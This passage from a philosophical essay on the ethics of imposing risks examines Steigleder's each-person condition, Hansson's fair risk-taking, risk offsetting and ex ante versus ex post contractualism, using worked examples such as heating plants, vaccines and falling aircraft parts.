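- Society must recognise, respect and by and large protect the basic rights of the people who face the greatest risks.
- Those people, or at least their descendants, must generally have opportunities to leave the disadvantaged group.

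Rawls's principle concerns wealth and power, whereas Steigleder applies the argument to risks. This changes who counts as least advantaged, since a rich family beside a chemical plant may face more danger than a poor family across town. It also makes the inequality harder to accept. A porter who earns less than a doctor still has a higher wage than he would if wages were equal, but some of the people who face the greatest risks will die, and the better prospects they had under the unequal system will then be worth nothing to them.

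Steigleder uses the example of the market economy, where the danger of losing one's job falls mostly on the weakest members of society. He argues that other economic systems might expose them to greater risks, and that a market society can offer them training and new kinds of work. Training gives a laid-off miner a way out of the disadvantaged group, but Steigleder's phrase "or at least their descendants" is less convincing. A miner who breathes dust for forty years gains little protection from a grandchild's chance of becoming a teacher, so better prospects for descendants can't replace the requirement that the miner be better protected too.

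### A million people in three groups

Suppose a million people each face a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000 of dying from the cold. A new heating technology would reduce this risk by 6 in 100,000 for everyone, but fumes from its plants would endanger people who live nearby. The table shows yearly risks of death per 100,000 people.

| Group | People | Risk without the technology | Risk averted | Risk added | Risk with the technology | Expected deaths with the technology |
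|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the plants | 900,000 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Near the plants | 90,000 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Next to the plants | 10,000 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |

The technology cuts expected deaths from 100 to 45.5 a year, so anyone who looks only at the total will introduce it. Under the each-person condition, it is impermissible as it stands, because the risk to the 10,000 people next to the plants rises from 10 to 14.

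Giving priority to the worst off can lead to either result. A strict version of this view compares only the worst position under each arrangement. That position is 10 in 100,000 without the technology and 14 with it, so the technology fails. A milder version gives extra weight to the losses of the people next to the plants. They suffer 0.4 additional expected deaths a year, while everyone else together is spared 54.9, so their losses would have to count

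54.9 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 137

times as much as other people's gains to tip the balance. Few defenders of the milder view would go that far.

Strict priority and the each-person condition give the same result here only because the people who lose also end up worst off. If a technology raised the risk to very safe people from 1 to 2 and lowered the risk to people in great danger from 20 to 10, strict priority would favour it, but the each-person condition would still exclude it.

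If a technology fails the condition, that is usually a reason to try improving it before giving it up. Filters would have to remove more than 40 percent of the risk from the fumes to bring the people next to the plants below their original risk of 10. Filters that removed half of it would leave the three groups with risks of 4, 6.5 and 9, and reduce expected deaths to 42.75 a year. If these filters cost $110 million a year, they would save 2.75 more lives a year than the technology without filters, at $40 million per life, which most cost-benefit analysts would consider far too much. But the filters also make the technology permissible. Heating with filters saves 57.25 lives a year compared with having no technology, so the filters cost about $1.9 million per life saved.

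The government could instead protect the same people against another danger. Suppose the 10,000 people next to the plants also face a yearly risk of 6 in 100,000 at an unguarded railway crossing, and a bridge would reduce that risk to 1 in 100,000. The bridge removes 5 in 100,000 and the heating technology adds 4, so the residents are slightly safer overall. This protects everyone only if they all use the crossing. If half of them never go near it, the bridge does not reduce their risk, even if the average risk in the neighbourhood falls.

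Even when the each-person condition is met, the remaining inequality may be unfair. With the filters, the people next to the plants face a risk of 9 and those far away a risk of 4. Tall chimneys might spread the fumes so evenly that everyone faced a risk of 9.5. Steigleder would not require this, since even the people next to the plants would be less safe than with the filters. But suppose moving the plants would change the risks to 5, 7 and 7. This arrangement is more equal and better for the worst off, so his Rawlsian argument seems to require it, although it raises expected deaths from 42.75 to 52. He may be able to avoid this result, because he says inequalities must either stay within certain limits or meet certain conditions. He does not define the limits, but a difference of 5 in 100,000 may fall within them.

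### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a similar criterion in 2003. Like Steigleder, he starts from a right not to be exposed to risks and asks when other considerations override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

The collectivist principle, which considers only total benefits, permits too much, and the individualist principle would stop almost all driving. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Everyone may drive if each person benefits more from the general permission to drive than they lose by being exposed to other drivers.

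This rule still lets people exchange only risks of the same kind, or "apples for apples". In Hansson's example, one person lives near a factory that makes product A, and another lives near a distant factory that makes product B. Each uses only the product made near the other. Suppose each factory adds 2 in 100,000 to its neighbours' yearly risk of death, and each product is a medicine that reduces its users' risk by 3 in 100,000. Each factory alone makes its own neighbour less safe, but together they make both people safer by 1 in 100,000. Hansson's next rule therefore permits a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

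That rule would allow a society in which one class of workers leads a protected life and the other does all the dangerous jobs, provided that the second class is slightly better off than it would be outside society. To exclude such a society, Hansson adds a requirement of justice: a person's exposure to risk must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". People exposed to risks have a right to a fair share of the advantages, and anyone who wants to expose a particular person to a risk must give sufficient reasons for exposing that person. Showing that the risk is small compared with the total benefit is not enough.

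The two criteria agree about the two-class society. Its dangerous jobs might satisfy the each-person condition, but they violate Steigleder's limits on inequality if the workers have no way out or if a fairer division of the work would make them safer. The criteria differ in what counts as an advantage. For Hansson, a higher income or a convenient product can help make up for a risk, whereas Steigleder counts only better protection of people's rights. If the people next to the heating plants received free electricity for their swimming pools, this could in principle count towards their fair share under Hansson's criterion, but under Steigleder's it would count only if they freely accepted the risk in return.

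Hansson's criterion also does not separately require that safer means be unavailable. A fair system in which everyone gains from two dangerous factories could meet it even if both factories could easily be made safer, although one might reply that a system with such needless risks does not treat people equitably. Steigleder's version is easier to apply to a particular technology because it specifies which kind of gain matters and when inequality is acceptable. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary. In *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson (2013) later connected fair exchanges of risk with people's equal influence over them. This addition is useful in the heating example, where the people who gain outnumber the 10,000 who lose by 99 to 1 and could outvote them.

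### Whether a small group can block a technology

Read literally, the each-person condition allows 10,000 people who would become less safe, or even one such person, to stop a technology that would save 54.5 lives a year. The consent requirement would similarly allow any resident of a town to keep out every car.

Unlike a veto based on consent, which depends on what people want, the each-person condition depends on how well protected they are. A resident who hates the look of the heating plants can't invoke it if the plants make that resident safer. Once filters have reduced the risk next to the plants to 9, the people who live there can no longer invoke it either. The condition also applies only to R-risks, so careful drivers, who impose A-risks, do not have to show that their journeys make each pedestrian better off.

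Even so, Endörfer (2025) observes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that many real cases involve two separate groups, one expected to gain and the other to lose. One example, borrowed from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, is Jeb, an Amish farmer who does not fly but lives under a busy flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. In this example, ten million people who gain nothing from air travel each have a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over their lifetimes, so about ten of them will be hit. Endörfer also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who argues that avoiding every remote risk to people who do not benefit would be extremely burdensome.

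The division between A-risks and R-risks removes part of this burden. If airlines inspect their aircraft carefully, the chance that a part will fall on somebody may count as a residual risk, which they are allowed to impose without benefiting Jeb. That is easier to accept for one flight than for a whole industry that can expect to injure ten people. For the industry, it is hard to avoid asking whether people like Jeb gain any protection in return.

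Another difficulty is that almost any group contains people at unusually high risk. In the heating example, the 90,000 people near the plants face an average risk of 9. Suppose a medical study shows that 5,000 of them have weak lungs and a risk of 12, while the other 85,000 face a risk of about 8.8. Before the study, everyone in this group seemed better protected with the technology than without it. Afterwards, 5,000 people have a complaint, although no one's exposure has changed. For any technology, investigators with enough medical knowledge could probably find someone it makes less safe.

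If the condition is judged by people's prospects beforehand, it can cover only differences that somebody could reasonably discover. This gives a ministry a reason not to look for vulnerable people, since it can more easily claim that everyone is better protected if it doesn't know of any. The burden of argument must therefore include a duty to look, at least where there is reason to suspect a difference, as there is with fumes and weak lungs. Finding a vulnerable group also makes it easier to help them. The ministry might install air purifiers in the homes of 5,000 people for a small fraction of the cost of rebuilding the plants.

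### Gains in one practice and losses in another

The railway bridge meets the each-person condition only if a gain in one practice may offset a loss in another. Steigleder's text supports this reading, because Steigleder writes of "social practices" in the plural that together leave each person better off, and of burdens that offset one another over time. There is also a good reason to allow such offsetting. Many common risks are by-products of a society's choice of institutions, as Cai (2022) points out in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*. If society chooses its factories, roads and hospitals, it seems reasonable to consider how these choices together affect a person's safety.

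But if any gain may offset any loss, the condition is too easy to meet, and almost every technology would pass. Suppose modern medicine, clean water and policing together reduce everyone's yearly risk of death by 1,000 in 100,000. A government could then build a plant beside one town, adding 500 in 100,000 to the inhabitants' risk, and truthfully say that they are still much safer than they would be without modern society.

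Recent work on offsetting helps to limit which gains count. Barry and Cullity's *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2021) asks when someone can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another that reduces risk by the same amount. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* (2024) illustrates their answer with a boat trip that releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. If the boater also removes 100 units during the trip, the town is no worse off than if the boater had stayed at home, and the trip seems permissible. But suppose the townspeople have already paid the boater to remove 100 units. The boater already owes them this removal, so it can't also offset the trip. The town's risk must instead be compared with what it would be if the boater removed the toxin as agreed without taking the trip.

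By the same principle, the government cannot use clean water and policing to justify the plant, because people have a right to this protection whether or not the plant is built. The railway bridge also counts only to the extent that it reduces the residents' risk below the level they were already entitled to. If railway law required barriers that would have reduced the risk at the crossing from 6 to 3 in 100,000, only the further reduction from 3 to 1 counts. The heating technology adds 4, so the residents' risk is still 2 in 100,000 higher than it ought to be.

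Preventing someone else's dangerous act is a more controversial way to offset a risk. Suppose a neighbour called Ned plans to release 100 units of toxin on a boat trip of his own, and the boater pays him to stay at home. According to Berkey, Barry and Cullity give the boater no credit for this, because they measure the danger against a situation in which neither trip takes place. Berkey agrees that the boater may not simply take Ned's place if nobody can remove the toxin, but considers their rule too strict where removal is possible. In Berkey's example, the river already contains 1,000 units, removing 100 would cost $100, and Ned would cancel his trip for $50. The boater has three options:

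| Option, each with the boater's own trip | Toxin in the river afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spend $100 on removing 100 units | 1,100 units |
| Pay Ned $50 to cancel | 1,100 units |
| Pay Ned $50 and spend $50 on removing 50 units | 1,050 units |

The combined option is best for the town and costs the boater no more than removing all 100 units. But Barry and Cullity give no credit for stopping Ned, so on their view the combined option is impermissible, while removing all 100 units and letting Ned go ahead is permissible. Berkey proposes that people who impose a risk should spend at least as much as it would cost to remove it in full, and use the money in whatever way reduces the danger most. They then could not spend less on the grounds that other people intend to do wrong.

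Berkey's rule would work well in the heating company's case. If a careless rival planned a second plant in the same neighbourhood, the company might protect residents best by buying out the rival and spending the rest of its filter budget on filters. The rule would prevent the company from using the rival's plan as an excuse to pollute, because the company would still have to spend at least as much as it would cost to remove its own risk entirely.

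The each-person condition requires that the people who gain are also the people who lose. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects that someone who emits greenhouse gases and pays for an equal reduction elsewhere may harm some people and help others. Barry and Cullity reply in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset* that possibly changing who suffers harm is different from making somebody's prospects worse. A tonne of carbon dioxide mixes into the atmosphere, so releasing one tonne and promptly removing another may alter which later storm hits which town, but nobody can identify in advance anyone whom the exchange makes less safe. Fumes from a heating plant do not mix in this way, so cleaner air in a distant city still leaves the people next to the plant with a risk of 14.

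The question is harder when the people who lose are already well off. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey describes a driver who raises the cancer risk in a wealthy neighbourhood for no good reason and could cancel this risk for $1,000. Suppose the same money would remove ten times as much risk from a poor neighbourhood. If the worst off have strict priority, the driver should spend it on the poor neighbourhood. Under Steigleder's theory, the driver should spend it on the wealthy one, having endangered its residents and so owing them the protection they had before.

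This answer is less attractive if the wealthy are safe only because they have shifted dangers onto others. Suppose a city of two districts, each with 50,000 residents, burns all its waste in the poorer one. The yearly risk of death is 20 in 100,000 in the poorer district and 2 in 100,000 in the richer one. Dividing the waste equally would give both districts a risk of 11 in 100,000, and expected deaths would remain at 11 a year. If the present arrangement were the baseline, this reform would fail the each-person condition because it would make the richer residents less safe. The proper baseline is the city without any waste burning, because the richer district has no claim to the safety it gained by sending its waste elsewhere. If rats and disease would expose everyone to a risk of 30 in 100,000 without burning, both arrangements satisfy the condition, and the equal one is better for the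 worst off. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* similarly argues that where background conditions are unfair, the main political duty is to make them fairer.

### Who counts as affected

To decide whether everyone is better protected, we need to know who is affected. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) suggests identifying the people who are exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who decide on it. One person can have several roles. A factory owner who lives beside the factory has all three, while a child in the next street may only be exposed. The requirement that each person be better protected matters most for people like the child, who bear a risk that others create and profit from.

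Non-users therefore count, but they may still benefit. Jeb never flies, yet a donated organ that arrives by air could save his life. If one in 500,000 people under the flight paths is saved this way and one in a million is hit by debris, air travel may leave them better protected overall. Airlines should have to show this with evidence, because it is easy to imagine an indirect benefit for almost anyone. It is less clear whether help counts if Jeb could have it but would refuse it on religious grounds. Since Steigleder asks how well people's rights are protected, an available treatment might count even if Jeb declines it, much as a fire brigade protects someone who hopes never to call it. But if a dangerous plant were built next to people who reject blood transfusions, it would be strange to count a better blood bank as protection for them.

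A national border does not change the calculation. If the 10,000 people next to the heating plants live across a river in another country, their risk still rises from 10 to 14. Steigleder formulates his criterion for a single society but calls this a simplification, because practices can extend far beyond one state. A state may help its own inhabitants first, but that does not entitle it to endanger foreigners. If a rich country buys hydrogen made in a dry, poor one, and making it uses so much water that the local wells run low, the buyers' cleaner air does not protect the people who depend on those wells. The project would also have to supply them with water, for instance from a desalination plant with spare capacity.

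Borders make the limits on inequality harder to meet. People living next to a plant in their own country can move to a safer district, vote and claim help from their government, while people across the border may be unable to do any of these things in the country that operates the plant. An agreement between the two governments could give the foreign residents some of these protections, but they have a claim to be better protected even if their own government fails to press it.

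Future people are the hardest group to include. Suppose a factory makes a product that saves lives today and buries waste that may leak into drinking water in 300 years. Herrler argues that human rights give present generations obligations to later ones, and that it is wrong to discriminate against people because of when they are born. On this view, people born in 300 years count as much as the factory's neighbours today. The factory may benefit these future people indirectly, by leaving them a richer society with better medicine, but they would probably have inherited much of this wealth without it, and wealth doesn't protect them from the waste if they don't know where it is.

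It is also unclear how to compare a future person's safety with the baseline. A large change in industry affects where people live and whom they meet, so after 300 years different people will exist than would have existed otherwise. Someone who drinks the polluted water might never have been born without the factory, and so cannot say that the factory made them less safe than they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem.

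If this ended the matter, people today could bury almost any waste, however dangerous. It is better to compare positions than particular individuals. Contractualists already do this, Endörfer explains, by considering the reasons that people in a certain position normally have, whoever those people turn out to be. Whoever lives above the waste in 300 years will have a strong reason to want clean water, and we can compare the danger to residents there with and without the factory. This departs from the literal wording of the each-person condition but preserves its purpose. It also requires a company to arrange protection now, for example by sealing the waste more securely, because people in 300 years cannot negotiate for a share of the benefits.

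### Whether to drop the condition

The case for dropping the condition is strongest when nobody can make the people next to the heating plants safer. Banning the technology would then prevent 0.4 expected deaths a year among them but lead to 54.9 more among everyone else. Over fifty years, that is 20 deaths prevented and 2,745 added. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the million people would face an annual risk of death of 4.55 in 100,000 with the technology and 10 in 100,000 without it, and would clearly want the technology.

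One can also reject the each-person condition without adding up different people's losses. Many contractualists accept what Endörfer calls the greater burden principle, that it is unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you if every alternative would burden others much more. Suppose the filters reduced the risk next to the plants only to 10.5 in 100,000. The technology would then raise a nearby resident's risk by 0.5 in 100,000, while a ban would leave somebody far from the plants with a risk 6 in 100,000 higher than if the technology went ahead. If we compare just these two people, the ban's burden is twelve times as great as the technology's. Contractualists who judge by prospects would therefore allow the technology, even though the condition forbids it.

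A defender of the condition can reply that the neighbour has a special claim because other people's choices create the danger from the fumes but not the danger from the cold. That is a good reason to give the neighbour's loss more weight, but it less clearly justifies an absolute condition, which gives infinite weight even to a loss of 0.5 in 100,000.

The strongest argument for keeping the condition is that many such decisions can together impose a large risk on the same people. Suppose a society introduces ten technologies, each of which saves 54.5 lives a year in total and adds 4 in 100,000 to the risk of the same 10,000 people. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they add 40 in 100,000 to these people's risk while making everyone else much safer. The same people could plausibly lose repeatedly, since land next to an existing plant is cheap and its residents often have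 little influence. They already know where they live, so imagining an equal chance of being anybody does not help them.

The condition also gives companies and governments more reason to look for ways to protect everyone affected. If a favourable total were enough to justify the technology, the heating company would have little reason to spend $110 million a year on filters. If the technology is impermissible without filters, everyone who wants cheaper and safer heating has a reason to pay for them. A technology that saves dozens of lives usually produces enough benefits to pay for protecting a small group, so cases in which that group cannot be protected should be rare. Dropping the condition because of those cases would weaken the incentive to protect people in all the others.

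It therefore seems better to keep the condition and allow a narrow exception for delay. Steigleder accepts that a society may postpone further safety measures if it has more urgent tasks, though he does not say that it may leave some people worse off meanwhile. Suppose the filters will take five years to build. Waiting for them would result in about 275 expected deaths among the people who live farther from the plants, while starting at once would result in two among the people next to them. A government could reasonably start at once if it had already ordered the filters and offered the nearby residents safer homes until the filters were ready. But it would then owe those who stayed more than a return to their old level of safety, because after five years at a risk of 14, they would need twenty years at 9 to bring their average risk back to 10.

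## What is owed to the person who is harmed

Suppose ten million people receive the vaccine mentioned earlier, which kills one recipient in a million but protects against a disease that would kill one in a hundred. The vaccine saves about 100,000 of them and kills about ten. Those ten had as much reason as anyone else to want it beforehand, but nearly all of them would have survived without it.

The vaccine meets the each-person condition if the condition concerns people's prospects, but not if every person must actually end up better off. Steigleder judges risks by what people can reasonably know beforehand, which suggests that the condition concerns prospects. But the ten people who die may still have a valid complaint even though their prospects were good. Contractualists have examined this problem more closely than anyone else.

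### Justifying an act to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own lives, and may not add their reasons together. Endörfer illustrates this with a choice between killing a man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob's objection to being killed is much stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so on this view killing him is wrong. It would still be wrong if ten billion people were uncomfortable.

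This resembles Steigleder's refusal to sacrifice one person for many. But Bob is certain to die, while most harmful conduct only might harm someone. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists cannot deal with ordinary risks. She thinks many of their principles add up harms under another name, and the rest would rule out all action if applied beyond a few odd cases. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a similar dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify. If they may object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. James recommends expected outcomes.

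### Frick's three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick defended this ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example and criticises it. A virus will kill a million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed | 0 |
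| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, but 1,000 identified children die because their genes make the vaccine useless | 1,000 |

Ex ante contractualists discount each objection by the improbability of the harm. A child's objection to Vaccine 2 is therefore only 0.1 percent as strong as an objection to certain death, and weaker than an objection to a paralysed leg. The objections of the children who are certain to die under Vaccine 3 are not discounted. So Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, although Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths.

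His main argument begins with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose that a life in full health has a value of 10, death a value of 0, and life with one paralysed leg a value of 8. Vaccine 1 gives Ann a value of 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of

0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2 for her. The same is true for each of the other children, so the authorities can regard their decision as the decision about Ann made a million times. If she dies, they can honestly tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given the evidence they had. Under Vaccine 3, they could not say this to the parents of a doomed child.

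Ex post contractualists instead give full weight to any harm they can expect somebody to suffer. With Vaccine 2, the chance that every child survives is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is less than one in 10^434. Some child will therefore die, and will lose far more than any child would under Vaccine 1. Ex post contractualists must choose Vaccine 1, and have no clear reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3.

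Defenders of the ex post view can reject the inference from one child to a million. If Ann is the only patient, her doctor does not know that Vaccine 2 will kill anyone, so choosing it can be reasonable even if it turns out badly. The authorities who give it to a million children know beforehand that they will fail some of them, which no doctor choosing for a single child knows.

This reply is coherent but hard to accept in this case, because the authorities would have to paralyse a million children, each of whose parents would beg for the other vaccine. Rüger favours a version of the ex post view but admits to finding Frick's argument very seductive.

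### Victims whom nobody can name

The ex ante view looks worse when somebody is already doomed but nobody knows who. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 who cannot benefit from Vaccine 3, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of being doomed, just as with Vaccine 2. Ex ante contractualists must therefore permit the vaccine. They must forbid it again if a technician recovers the names, even though the same children would die in both cases.

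Rüger also describes a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is made of ordinary glass and the others of heavy glass. You must let the villain shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, whose cracking glass will permanently disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is where. Each hostage's expected value is then

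- 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and
- 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

Ex ante contractualists must let Zeta die in this case, but they would have to save her if only fifteen hostages were in heavy boxes, because the threshold is twenty. Rüger objects that this allows many lesser injuries to outweigh a death, a result contractualists set out to avoid.

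An ex ante contractualist can answer that all 26 hostages, including Zeta, would choose the shot at the ordinary box if asked. That answer has some force, since they would be choosing for themselves. But Zeta is already in the ordinary box, so the villain's shot isn't a lottery in which she might have been lucky. Her prospects look as good as everyone else's only because of the paint on the glass.

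Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes discounting people's objections by the objective risk they face, instead of by the risk estimated from what people know. It discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which officials must release hazardous dust over one of two states. In Florida, one named man would lose a leg, while in California, each of forty million people would face a small risk of death. Suppose exactly one Californian would die. On Steuwer's proposal, each Californian's objection is tiny if chance air currents would determine who dies. But if the dust kills only people with a certain gene, and one Californian has it, that person's objection has full weight, even if nobody can find out who it is.

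This gives an attractive answer about Zeta, but it depends on which events are really due to chance. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of this kind exist. If every worker who breathes a toxin either has or lacks the traits that make it dangerous, as in Perry's example, each future victim is already certain to be harmed. Discounting by objective risk would then discount nothing, and Steuwer's view would become the ex post view.

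### A trapped miner and a box that may be empty

Ex ante contractualists often have to favour identified people over larger numbers of unidentified ones. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones will die unless the mine's owners pay for a costly rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and the alternative would reduce each other miner's risk by only two percentage points.

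If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that rescuing Jones instead would go too far. He suggests that the greater loss of life may be a reason against the rescue that lies outside contractualism. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could appeal to the same reason whenever their theory gives an unwelcome answer, and that a theory that relies so heavily on outside reasons is not worth much on its own.

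In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) offers ex post contractualists a different reason to favour identified people. Suppose you must either pull the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, aimed at a person in front of you, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska argues that you must destroy the box, because you certainly owe the person in front of you a justification, whereas there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. But anyone in the box is just as real as the person facing the gun, and has as much to lose. The distinction also makes little difference to standing practices. A vaccination programme for ten million people will almost certainly kill someone, and the authorities owe that person a justification.

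### What the ex post view forbids

If one foreseeable death is enough to rule out a practice, few useful practices will be permitted. Endörfer tries to limit how many are ruled out by counting only foreseeable harms. A harm is foreseeable for Endörfer if each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it, or if it is nearly certain that at least one person will. These two tests are not quite the same. When a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is only about 63 percent. When ten million people face that risk from falling aircraft parts, as in the case of the Amish farmer Jeb, the chance is 99.995 percent.

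Either test allows one person to make breakfast, but neither protects breakfast as a general practice. Suppose one piece of toast in five billion starts a fire that kills a neighbour. A country that makes 50 million pieces a day would expect three or four such deaths a year, while going without toast would not kill or seriously injure anyone.

The ex post view is much less restrictive about practices that save lives. If the strongest objections on both sides are equally serious, Endörfer allows the number of people to break the tie. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two patients will die if the drivers obey the traffic rules. Someone on each side would lose their life, so the second patient decides the case in favor of speeding. James defends the same exemption on ex ante grounds, because each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day.

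Practices that meet Steigleder's criterion will therefore usually pass the ex post test as well. The criterion permits R-risks only to avert greater R-risks, so the harms on both sides are grave. In the vaccine example at the start of this section, ten deaths are weighed against 100,000. The ex post view is hardest to accept for activities such as making toast, where the benefit is convenience, and Steigleder permits many of these as A-risks if people take enough care.

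The each-person condition nevertheless resembles the ex ante view more closely, because it compares people's prospects with and without a practice. When ties are broken by numbers, it doesn't matter whether the people saved are also the people endangered, so this method could permit the heating technology that makes its nearest neighbours less safe. The condition is also stricter than ex ante contractualism, which allows one person's larger gain to outweigh another's smaller loss. It is closest to the ex ante Pareto principle that Frick uses in the argument about Ann, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any other. Frick treats better prospects for everyone as a sufficient reason to act, while Steigleder treats them as only one of several conditions a practice must meet.

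### When the victims become known

New knowledge can change the result of any test based on prospects, as it did for the people with weak lungs near the heating plants. Suppose researchers discover that the vaccine kills only people with a gene that one person in a million has. The ten carriers among the ten million then face a 100 percent risk of dying from the vaccine, against 1 percent from the disease. Vaccinating them is no longer permissible, although neither the vaccine nor their bodies have changed.

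Here the change of verdict is sensible, because doctors can act on the discovery. They can leave out the ten carriers, vaccinate everyone else and perhaps protect the carriers by stopping the disease from spreading. Rüger's case of the lost names is different. Suppose the authorities have two vaccines, each useless for a different group of 1,000 children, and have already picked one at random. If they then learn who is in the first group, switching vaccines would save those children but let the other group die. Rüger rightly calls this an unnecessary second lottery. Knowing who is at risk matters much more morally when it makes it possible to protect someone than when it only reveals who will die.

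The extent of the duty to look for vulnerable people depends partly on cost. If a gene test cost $2 a person, it would cost $20 million in total and save ten lives, at $2 million each, so refusing it would be hard to defend. If the test cost $200 a person, it would cost $200 million per life, and the money could probably protect far more people in other ways. Frick allows the authorities to go ahead without a very expensive test. They can then tell a victim's family that finding the carriers would have meant leaving others without equally important protection. They cannot say this if they avoided a cheap test because its results might have delayed the programme.

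### Society as insurer

Some people will still be harmed however careful the search, and Steigleder's assistance condition requires society to insure them. Most people usually gain more from a risky practice than the minority who gain least, so people should contribute in proportion to their benefit. The main recipients should be those most disadvantaged by the distribution of risks.

Suppose a new dam protects a million people from drought. Each of the 900,000 people in the city gains five times as much protection as each of the 100,000 people in the valley, who also face some danger from the dam. If the insurance costs $46 million a year, each city resident should pay $50 and each valley resident $10:

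900,000 × $50 + 100,000 × $10 = $46 million.

Charging people in proportion to the safety they gain is fair if they are about equally rich. But poor people often gain the most safety from a new technology because they were in the most danger without it. If a heating system reduces a poor tenant's yearly risk of death from 20 to 5 in 100,000 and a rich homeowner's from 4 to 3, the tenant would pay fifteen times as much. Steigleder's principle that citizens contribute according to their resources should limit what the tenant pays. It also helps to count people's profits and savings from a practice as part of their benefit, even though these do not help to justify the practice.

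Similarly, giving priority to the most disadvantaged makes more sense for spending on a whole group, such as a rescue station in the valley or training for people who have to move away, than for treating individuals. If a burst pipe at the dam breaks the legs of a valley resident and a visitor from the city, it would be odd to treat the resident first just for being more disadvantaged.

Insurance can also weaken an operator's reasons to be careful. A company that knows taxpayers will support everyone it injures may spend less on maintenance. Steigleder argues that some minor risks are permissible because the agent can repair any damage, but insists that the agent pay for it rather than an uninvolved third party. The same idea suggests a sensible arrangement for larger dangers, in which the state pays victims at once and then recovers the money from any operator that failed to take proper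 precautions.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

It may seem obvious that compensation should go to the people who are injured. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's lost arm. The airlines can promise this sum to everyone who suffers such an injury, or they can pay each of the ten million people under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. With ten expected victims, both schemes cost $5 million. Each person's expected payment is also the same:

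$500,000 × 0.000001 = $0.50.

A person who cares only about expected payments has no reason to prefer the promise, and should prefer the cash if the airlines raise the advance payment to $1. After the accident, the airlines could then tell Jeb that they had already paid him his dollar. Endörfer calls this result callous and sees it as a serious objection to the ex ante view. The ex post view avoids this result because Jeb's injury counts in full and only a payment of similar size can answer his objection.

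One reply is that everyone has a separate duty to help an injured person. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty only requires taking Jeb to hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If it requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive. The second half is weaker. A theory isn't refuted when its rival also gives the right answer, and the ex ante view would still be less restrictive about deaths, which aid cannot repair.

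Another reply is that people dislike risk and would prefer insurance to a small advance payment. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment would change their minds, and mentions $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers, whereas promising to compensate victims would cost each passenger five cents. Each passenger could reasonably object to paying $1,000, even if we don't add up their losses. But Endörfer needs only a payment that people would accept, and many might well take $5 instead of insurance against a one-in-a-million accident.

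Steigleder has a better answer, because his theory measures people's prospects by how well their rights are protected. A guarantee of treatment, an income and an artificial arm would protect each of the ten million people from destitution if they were injured, and fifty cents would not. The guarantee therefore gives them better prospects even before anyone is injured, although the expected payments are equal. So Steigleder can judge a practice by people's prospects and still require real help for the people it injures.

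### Whether payment can make a risk permissible

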